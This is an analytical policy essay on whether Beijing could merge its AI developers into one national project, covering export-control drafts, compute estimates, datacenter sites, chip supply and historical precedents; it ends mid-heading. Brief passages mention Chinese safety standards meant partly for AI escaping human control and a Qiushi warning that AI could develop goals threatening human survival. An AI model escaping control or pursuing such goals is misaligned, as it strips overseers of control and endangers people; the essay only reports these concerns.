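In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry began meeting with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, some of them unreleased. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, said the talks covered both closed and open models. Officials worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to attack Chinese software.

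A group of Chinese legal experts had already suggested such a system in May. Basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models at all, or could use them only inside China.

The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on October 16 was milder. It adds 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the commerce ministry's explanation, and *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists some of the bans.

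| How the technology would leave China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app, a programming interface or a small version on their own device | Not covered |
| The technology is already public, through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |
| A company releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
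| A company installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Export licence |
| Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Export ban |

The ministries took comments on the draft until November 15 but required companies to register exports of these technologies in the meantime. Registration can be fast. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on October 22, six days after the draft came out, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing.

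The proposal may have softened because companies objected, as they had in 2023, or because the July reports described only the toughest ideas under discussion. The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy offers a broader explanation. Officials usually tighten control when Chinese AI is strong and relax it when the economy is weak, but since early 2025 both conditions have held. An export control with an automatic licence for open-source release suits a government that wants both control and growth.

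The draft matters for Plan A because the plan's agreement would stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their best models. Beijing could do this without a new mechanism if it stopped granting the licence automatically, but it could also easily reverse that step.

China does not yet have a comparable check for dangerous abilities before a model is released at home. The Party called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time DeepSeek released R1. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a test of AI models for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. In November, officials described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly in case AI escapes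 human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable for them. If the final standards cover development, they could apply to the private training and internal use that the filing regime misses.

### Party committees, golden shares and advice on chips

Officials can also influence a company's decisions from inside, in less direct ways. Chinese law requires companies to allow Party organizations, and the Party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three Party members. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions, while in a private company it has looser duties, which include promoting Party policy and making sure the company obeys the law.

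ByteDance shows how this can work. In April 2018 regulators closed its popular joke-sharing app. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly, promised to strengthen Party work in the company, and said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The closure made the company change course, and the larger role for the Party was part of the apology. A Party committee may keep managers informed about what officials want, but this episode does not show one choosing a research project.

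A golden share is a small state stake with special rights, typically 1% of the subsidiary that holds a company's important licences. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies bought such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official with experience in internet regulation. ByteDance says it needed the arrangement for a news licence. The other two directors can outvote the official, but the official can learn about a large purchase or a new product before the public does. That early information might be more useful than the vote for enforcing a limit on AI training.

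Advice on chips comes closest to influencing research. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This instruction pushes developers towards Chinese hardware, which affects how they train their models.

The same newspaper had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 succeeded. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run on the chips, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The report linked the delay of DeepSeek's next model to these problems, although the Carnegie Endowment mentions a simpler possible cause, a shortage of high-end chips.

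If the report is right, officials persuaded DeepSeek, China's most famous AI company, to change an important research decision. They could not make the change work, and DeepSeek was able to reverse it.

### Orders to share models, staff and chips

To build a national project, officials would have to tell DeepSeek, for example, to give its unreleased weights to Alibaba or send its researchers to a state site. The travel, investment and export measures of 2025 and 2026 instead keep people, money and technology from reaching foreigners, and leave them divided among the same Chinese companies.

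Some of the measures would make a merger harder. Zhejiang's authorities told headhunters not to approach DeepSeek's staff, which made it harder for researchers to move to its Chinese rivals. At the commerce ministry's meetings with developers, officials discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology a national security offence. Such a rule could protect a developer's secrets from Chinese competitors as well as American ones.

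Beijing has legal powers it could use to consolidate the AI industry. A 2010 law on national defence mobilization lets governments requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the country's leaders have ordered a mobilization. The law might well cover datacenters, but it is less clear how it would apply to model weights. A requisition order also cannot make rival research teams cooperate.

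A government could also give such orders in secret. But unnamed sources told journalists about the travel and investment limits, and a merger would affect far more people, so some news of it would probably get out. The companies' behaviour would be better evidence than a leak. A merger would become a serious possibility if several leading developers stopped releasing competing models at about the same time, or if one company's chips began training another's model.

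### Private ownership and the power to punish

Private ownership does not make a Chinese company independent of the state, even when its founder has firm control. Liang Wenfeng can decide almost any shareholder vote at DeepSeek, yet officials reportedly decided which investors could meet him and which of his employees could travel.

A government that can ruin a company may not be able to run its research. Guo and Xu's claim that the Party commands even private firms is persuasive for share sales and foreign deals, which are single events that somebody has to announce or submit for approval. Directing research means choosing among experiments and noticing when a team is only pretending to try. Officials who could stop Ant's listing in a day would not necessarily be able to tell a promising training method from a useless one.

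The Party and state may not know what the companies are doing. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA, which cited the technology site Gizmodo. The suspicion is unconfirmed. If it is correct, two of the most closely watched companies in China were sending user data to an American competitor, and their main regulator had to investigate to find out.

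An international limit on AI would consist mostly of prohibitions, which suit the powers Chinese officials already use. Beijing could ban training runs above a certain size without running DeepSeek's research, but it would need to know when such a run was happening. A company can start one without filing a model, crossing a border or selling a share. It does need many chips in one place or closely connected, so the officials enforcing the ban would have to know who operates China's big datacenters and what runs in them.

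## Checking how concentrated China's computing power is

China's AI chips are spread among internet companies, state telecom carriers, private landlords and local governments, and Chinese companies rent many more abroad. The largest measured Chinese site holds roughly 7% of the chips inside the country. In AI 2027, a single site has 60% of them by August 2027. The story depends more on this concentration than on China's total, because one project trains each model and chips that belong to other companies don't help it.

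### The argument for pooling chips

The AI Futures Project explained its reasoning in *Why America Wins* (2025). It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to last through 2027. But the American chips belonged to many companies. Google had the most, with about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5% to 10%, compared with barely 1% for DeepSeek.

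The post then supposes that China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, while American companies stay separate and the largest grows to between 15% and 20%. That company would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the merged Chinese project and 15 to 20 times as much as DeepSeek alone.

The comparison with DeepSeek exaggerates what a merger would add, because other Chinese companies have far more compute. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's datacenter capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). If ByteDance also had a fifth of the country's AI chips, it would have 3% of the world total, and leading a merged project would roughly triple its compute instead of multiplying it by ten.

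The table below adds Kokotajlo's rough guess that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast.

| Chinese competitor | Share of world compute | American leader's compute | American leader's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 1% | 15 to 20 times as much | 3.6 to 4.2 times as fast |
| A company with a fifth of China's chips | 3% | 5 to 6.7 times as much | 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast |
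| Merged project | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times as much | 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast |

On these figures, the merger makes China a near-equal. Without it, even the strongest Chinese company would do research at less than half the American leader's speed.

### How much compute China has

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy. It adds up four sources of chips, in H100-equivalents:

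| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Estimated sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulations based on reported cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and estimates of shipments |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation based on known projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones |
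| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figures for smuggled and rented chips are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's simulation originally gave 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents for 2025. The estimate rose to 312,000 after news of a single alleged plot, in which executives at the server maker Supermicro planned to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

Published estimates of China's share of the world's compute range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's figures for the same chips come to about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of a world total of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers brings the total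 to 1.8 million, or 9%, and adding rented chips brings the share to 14%.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to reach a similar figure for the chips inside China. It estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two counts are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

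ChinaTalk also published a check from the demand side. Its author estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, but according to the ChinaTalk article, both could still be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Official figures do not settle the question. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the same date, equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if it was measured the same way. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on verified Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage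 is limited and China publishes little.

A merged project could not move rented foreign chips to a guarded site in Jiangsu. It could draw only on the 9% or 10% of world compute inside China, about as much as *Why America Wins* assigns to the project alone. If it gathered two-thirds of that, as the post assumes, it would have about 6% of the world total. An American leader with 15% to 20% would then have 2.5 to 3.3 times as much, so the merged project would no longer be nearly equal.

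The American side is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, well short of 15% of the world total. A Chinese project with 1.2 million would be close to OpenAI's level. Google owns about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, but rents some of them to other companies, including Anthropic. The gap between the two countries' leading projects would therefore depend on how much compute the American leader keeps for research, as well as on a Chinese merger.

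### Who has the chips

Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the largest American companies. Epoch AI's data groups all Chinese buyers together, so it cannot show whether ByteDance, Alibaba or a state telecom carrier owns the most.

The best substitute is SemiAnalysis's map of more than 1,000 datacenters run by over 60 operators. It measures electrical capacity, not chips. ByteDance is the largest user, but it rents nearly all its space from other companies. The state telecom carriers owned most of the market in the 2010s and still own a third of national capacity. SemiAnalysis sells the full data. Other published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

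Electrical capacity makes China look stronger in AI than it is. Everlyn and colleagues put data center capacity at 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, so China has 43% as much. By Epoch AI's estimate, it has only about a seventh as much AI compute. Many Chinese data centers contain ordinary servers or stand partly empty, and Chinese AI chips use more power. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power.

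Alibaba builds its own datacenters and designs chips. Its T-Head subsidiary has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,500 H100s. Huawei sells chips to its competitors and keeps some for its own cloud. Tencent's share is harder to estimate, but its spending is rising quickly. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. All three spent more cash than they brought in.

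Local governments have also tried to attract AI datacenters. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, the developers of 39 projects planned to install over 115,000 Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. Authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved most of the projects. The chips would provide about as much compute as China's largest measured site, but the plans do not show that anyone obtained them.

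Moving this compute into one project would be more complicated than it looks from a national total. At a rented datacenter, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may use them. Many chips are also already serving customers. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, for example, has 345 million monthly users. A merger would not free the chips that run Doubao unless the government was willing to degrade or close the service.

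### The largest single sites

- The Ulanqab campus of VNET, a datacenter landlord, has about 123,000 H100-equivalents and could have 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. ByteDance may own and use the chips, but this is speculative.
- Huawei's Horinger campus has about 81,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028.
- Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, has about 32,000, according to Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. Its Nvidia H20 chips are much better suited to running models than to training them.
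- DeepSeek plans a site with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger counts each of these chips as about half an H100, so DeepSeek would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents there.

Three of the four are in Inner Mongolia, where land and electricity are cheap and the cool climate makes cooling easier. They belong to different companies, so their shared location is not a sign of a merged project.

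The Horinger figure has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. To estimate it in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the servers could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the company would have installed, assuming it installed them four months after sale. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of the four AI buildings were running.

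By their estimate, Horinger had used only 11% of all Ascend 910C chips sold. Even Huawei, which designs the chips, has not put most of them at one of its largest sites.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI datacenter, has around 1.1 million H100-equivalents of compute. That is about 14 times as much as Horinger has, and more than half of ChinaTalk's earlier estimate for all the chips inside China. AI 2027 puts 5 million H100-equivalents at the CDZ in August 2027, about 13 times what Epoch AI projects for the Ulanqab campus at nearly the same date.

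Cottier and Bye searched the main datacenter regions and examined several large sites closely, but they may have missed one. Another Ulanqab campus opened in August 2026, and its owner, Envision, calls it the world's largest single AI computing facility. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) gives its planned capacity as 2 gigawatts, but that doesn't show how many chips are there now. A site on the scale of the CDZ would still be hard to hide, because its cooling equipment would need to be more than ten times as large as Horinger's.

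### New chips from Huawei, Nvidia and smugglers

Chinese-made chips account for more than half of new sales in China, but Nvidia still dominates the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Software is one reason. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

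That preference may be weakening. Meituan, the food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If it is true, a company outside the usual list of leading developers has assembled and used a large cluster of domestic chips without any national merger.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. The United States bans its sale to China, and Chinese suppliers are only starting to make it in quantity. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the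 two gives a gap in computing power of about 100 to 1.

Rhodium Group forecasts that in 2027 Chinese factories could make enough processors for anywhere from 1.2 million to more than 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips, depending on what share of the processors work and how much factory capacity goes to AI. A shortage of memory could prevent Huawei from finishing many of these chips.

Legal imports could change China's position faster. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Progress, another think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Two weeks later, Nvidia's chief executive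 announced that production would restart. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so that first batch alone had twice the computing power of China's largest measured site.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers gathered evidence from cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and from investigations of chips on sale inside China. Epoch AI warns that some of the same chips probably appear in both sets. A gap in trade records may be another sign of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

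### How separate companies kept pace

Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind. If a Chinese company needed a merged project's compute to compete, DeepSeek and Moonshot should have fallen far behind by now.

A simple calculation shows how much of this needs explaining. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. A follower can therefore match an older model with fewer chips than the leader used. The leader also had fewer chips when it trained that older model. Suppose that both companies' compute triples every year. Together, the two trends reduce the follower's disadvantage by a factor of about 8.5 a year, which gives this formula:

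Lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(8.5)

By the formula, DeepSeek should be 15 to 17 months behind, since it has a fifteenth to a twentieth of the leader's compute. A company with a fifth of China's chips should be 9 to 11 months behind, and the merged project in *Why America Wins* should be 2 to 4 months behind. The real lag is several months shorter than the formula predicts for separate companies, and at its shortest it matches the prediction for the merged project.

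The formula assumes that every company uses the same share of its compute for training. American companies may use more of theirs to serve customers, which would shorten the expected lag. The formula also compares only models that the public can use. If American companies have much better models that they haven't released, the real lag is longer.

Efficient methods are part of the explanation, but only where they beat the general trend, which the formula already includes. Rhodium Group gives the example of Kimi K3, for which Moonshot used a new technique that reportedly made training about 25% more efficient. In the formula, that is worth little more than one month. Several such improvements could close much of the gap if American developers did not have equally good ones. But Chinese companies publish many of their methods, so rivals can soon copy them.

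Distillation probably explains more, because it saves a follower many of the experiments the leader had to run. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's o1, and the two performed about equally well. Egan writes that many people believe DeepSeek used OpenAI's know-how, gained through either distillation or informal conversations. Distillation would also help explain why Chinese companies have stayed close without taking the lead, since it works best when a stronger model already exists. But nobody outside the companies knows how much they rely on it.

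Rented compute could make individual companies much stronger than a count of chips inside China suggests. ByteDance uses a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba and Tencent have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, not counting hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western clouds.

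Companies seem able to use this compute for large training runs, since a run can take place entirely inside one foreign datacenter. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that a run can stay within one datacenter, and suggested that Chinese rules on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. Moonshot reportedly warned that losing overseas compute could double the time between its major releases, which also suggests that the foreign chips matter for training.

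Smuggled chips are powerful enough to train leading models, and they make up between a quarter and a third of the compute inside China. They are less useful in very large clusters, because Nvidia will not repair them. They also cannot explain how companies did so well with so little compute nationally, because the national total already includes them.

Chinese developers say a shortage of computing power is holding them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese companies could manage only tens of billions. He also blamed the shortage for China's disadvantage in talent, because researchers prefer to work where they can run more experiments. Liang was raising money for datacenters at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize the problem, but Alibaba and Zhipu had made similar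 complaints a few months earlier.

The AI Futures Project attributes the short lag to companies constantly learning each other's secrets by testing released models, reading papers and hiring researchers. It argues that this keeps all the big developers in both countries within about a year of each other. This is persuasive, and it means that a Chinese company could stay close to the frontier without a merger as long as the leaks continue.

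The post's case for pooling is stronger for a later period, when AI does most of the research. The leader might then keep its best models private, leaving followers nothing to distill. Compute would also become the main limit on progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that using AIs to multiply the number of top researchers by a thousand would make progress only 25 times faster, because they would all share the same chips. The record since 2023 is weak evidence about that later period.

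The American restrictions of late 2026 are a better test, because they reduce both distillation and access to overseas compute. Zhipu has already missed a release date. If Chinese models fall 15 months or more behind during 2027, their earlier success probably depended on American models and foreign datacenters, and Beijing would have a much stronger reason to pool the chips it has left. If the lag stays near seven months, separate companies can apparently keep pace using the chips and methods they have at home.

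## Judging whether a single national project could form

AI 2027 dates the start of China's merger to mid-2026, so readers can already check five of its predictions. By December 2026, one had partly come true, events had contradicted two, and there was no public evidence that the other two had come true.

### AI 2027's predictions for 2026

| Prediction | When AI 2027 expects it | Verdict | Main evidence |
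|---|---|---|---|
| The leadership decides to pursue AGI | Mid-2026 | Partly happened | A cautious phrase in the new Five-Year Plan |
| AI companies must share information | Mid-2026 | No public evidence | Companies report to ministries, not to each other |
| Researchers merge into one collective | Shared model weights by the end of 2026, full merger by mid-2027 | Contradicted so far | Rival releases and new competitors |
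| A secure central site at Tianwan | Mid-2026 | No public evidence | The largest measured sites are elsewhere and have different owners |
| Most new chips go to that site | Over 80% in mid-2026, over 90% by the end of the year | Contradicted | Companies are still buying chips for their own sites |

The leadership's clearest statement about AGI is in the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and suggests that "explore" reflects doubts in Beijing about whether current methods are the only route. Commenters on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* debated whether the Chinese phrase means AGI or just "general-purpose"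 AI. One argued that the goal will attract state resources either way, because the priorities in a five-year plan usually affect which provincial leaders get promoted.

The rest of the plan mostly continues existing policy. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found many phrases copied almost word for word from the 2025 "AI+" policy, and Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) described the central government's tone as remarkably subdued. Half a sentence in a 140-page plan is much less than the big AI push to which the General Secretary "commits fully" in AI 2027.

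Some people in the Party are considering more extreme possibilities. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The Qiushi article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. A leader who believed the warning could reasonably want either a national project or an international limit.

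AI 2027 predicted that rival developers would have to share their research. No such sharing has been reported, but it would be easy to hide, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence against the prediction. Companies do have to give the state information, as DeepSeek and MiniMax did when they registered their releases in October, but it goes to officials, not competitors. The closest thing to sharing within the industry is between developers and chipmakers. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reported that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted their products to a new SenseTime model by the day of its release, which they had good commercial reasons to do.

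The number of separate developers is growing. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that companies from other parts of the technology industry have started building large language models, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the game studio miHoYo. AI 2027 sets its full merger in mid-2027, so this assessment could still change.

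The conclusion about the Tianwan site is the least certain, because it rests mainly on a lack of news. Recent satellite images of the plant would be better evidence. The chip prediction is easier to test. In AI 2027's main text, over 80% of new chips go to the site, while in the summary by Kokotajlo and colleagues, all of them do. In the scenario, China added 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. Even if it added chips no faster after that, 80% of six months' supply would be 600,000, nearly five times as many as the largest measured site in China has. DeepSeek, meanwhile, is planning its own large site in Inner Mongolia.

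The events AI 2027 predicts may still happen, but later than it forecast. If events since its publication unfold at 65% of the scenario's pace, the rate the AI Futures Project measured for 2025, the leadership's decision would come around March 2027, the sharing of weights around November 2027 and the full merger in the second half of 2028. These dates assume that Chinese leaders are responding to what AI can do, not to American export controls or their own economy.

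### What a secret project would leave visible

A small secret project could easily escape notice, since it would not appear in company registers or model filings. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing missing chips, because Epoch AI's range for the number of smuggled chips is so wide that a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would fit well within it.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, suggests that China could put such a cluster in an aluminium smelter or an industrial park near a large dam, where heavy electricity use would look normal. CSIS expects that the United States might discover major Chinese advances only one or two years later. It also mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several datacenters. If that works well enough, a national project would not need one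 enormous site.

A project on the scale of AI 2027's would be much harder to hide, mainly because of its effects on the rest of the industry. If it took most of the country's new chips, ByteDance and Alibaba would have too few to expand their services, and their customers would notice. If it took the best researchers, other companies' models would stop improving. Satellite images would also show the site's cooling equipment, even if its electricity use were disguised.

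A secret state laboratory remains possible, even though the evidence is strongly against a merger of the whole industry. If one exists, an agreement would need ways to detect it as well as to police the commercial developers.

### Chinese precedents for pooling effort

Beijing has organised several large technology programmes, but none of the five below involved forcing private rivals to merge.

| Programme | Did Beijing merge private rivals? | How long it took |
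|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons and the first satellite | No, the state controlled the institutes and factories | Almost 10 years to an atomic bomb, 15 to a satellite |
| "Whole-nation system" for key technologies | No, companies and institutes take on assigned projects | No fixed end; leaders approved the current version in 2022 |
| National semiconductor fund | No, it invests in competing manufacturers | Three rounds of funding between 2014 and 2024 |
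| Advanced lithography | No, Huawei reportedly coordinates companies and institutes | About six years to a prototype |
| Science ministry reorganisations | No, they affected only government bodies | Five years from expansion to partial reversal |

China's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for AI 2027's secure zone. Mao Zedong and other leaders decided in January 1955 to build a bomb. Scientists moved to guarded sites in remote areas such as Qinghai, and from 1962 a commission under Premier Zhou Enlai settled disputes between ministries. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. But the state had taken over nearly all private industry by the end of 1956, so it had no founders or foreign shareholders to overrule. The programme also didn't need equipment that companies were already using to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

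The phrase "whole-nation system" originally described how China trained Olympic athletes. Chinese leaders now use it to mean concentrating money and talent on technologies that China cannot reliably buy abroad. The state sets the goals, and companies, universities and institutes work on parts of the problem. Xi Jinping applied the phrase to AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, but China's AI developers have continued to compete since then, so its use is not a sign that they will merge.

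The national semiconductor fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It has backed competing chip manufacturers, including SMIC and Hua Hong. In 2022, investigators looking into suspected corruption detained several people who had managed its money. The fund shows that Beijing will pay for a technology for a decade without choosing a single company, and that a large pool of state money can be badly supervised.

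The lithography effort is the best recent precedent for a national project. It aims to build a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML can currently supply such machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Huawei was coordinating companies and state institutes across the country, that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, and that some Huawei staff slept at work during the week. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. CSIS had earlier reported a target of volume production by 2027, but Reuters's sources considered 2030 more realistic for working chips.

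This programme has the secrecy and central coordination of AI 2027's merger, but China had no group of successful lithography companies whose products would suffer. The engineers also had an existing machine to copy, and a Chinese AI project would lose that advantage if it took the lead.

The science ministry's history shows that centralization can fail even inside the government. In 2018 the ministry took over responsibilities from 15 other state organisations, and according to CSIS the administrative work overwhelmed it. In 2023 Beijing moved many of the ministry's duties elsewhere and created a Party body above it, the Central Science and Technology Commission. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang leads both the commission and a group that steers semiconductor policy, so Beijing does have a senior official who could run a national AI project.

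Beijing can merge rivals quickly when it owns them. Its two state-owned train makers, CSR and CNR, announced their merger at the end of 2014 and completed it within six months. They had once been a single company, made similar products, and had the state as their controlling shareholder, none of which is true of DeepSeek and ByteDance.

### The state's own AGI work in Wuhan

State-backed researchers are already trying to build AGI, but mostly with methods other than those in AI 2027. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two efforts in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan.

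The older effort began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone's authorities planned a general AI platform for the city's factories, businesses and laboratories. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters. It resembles an ordinary large model in this respect, but its developers want it to keep learning from the situations in which people use it.

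The newer and more unusual effort is an institute that Peking University opened in Wuhan in November 2022 to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He believes real AGI requires embodiment, meaning that an AI must learn by acting in a physical environment or a close simulation of one.

A large language model begins by learning to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous, fixed collection. The simulator instead models a society:

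1. It combines data about individuals, groups and public services.
2. It creates a virtual population of up to millions of agents, each with its own values and needs.
3. The agents interact in a three-dimensional environment, so that researchers can study how a policy or a rumour might spread.
4. Officials can use the results to manage the city, for example by monitoring the movement of people, and the AI is supposed to become more capable as it learns from what happens.

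Zhu's group sums up its approach as "small data, big tasks". The developers also want to build values into the AI from the start, and Hannas and colleagues expect those values to include the Party's priorities.

The computing power involved is modest. The Wuhan AI Computing Center, which hosts Zidong Taichu, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. If this figure is for 16-bit operations, as in the national statistics, it equals about 400 H100s. Wuhan's projected total for 2025 was 30 exaflops, or about 30,000 H100s, shared among many organisations. Huawei's Horinger campus has well over twice that citywide total.

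Hannas and colleagues consider Wuhan a likely forerunner of a national system, because China often tests new technology in one place first. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main research funder, has included similar simulations in its guide for AGI projects. But much of the evidence about the simulator comes from its developers and the Chinese press, and that evidence does not show that the simulator is becoming generally intelligent. An AI that predicts crowds well might be very useful to a city government without being a step towards AGI.

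The state's AGI research is also divided. CSET identifies two main blocs, one around the Academy of Sciences and the other around Peking University, Tsinghua University and Zhu's Beijing institute. They work in the same zone and began collaborating more closely in 2024, but the state has not merged even these two publicly funded groups.

### The case that Beijing will consolidate

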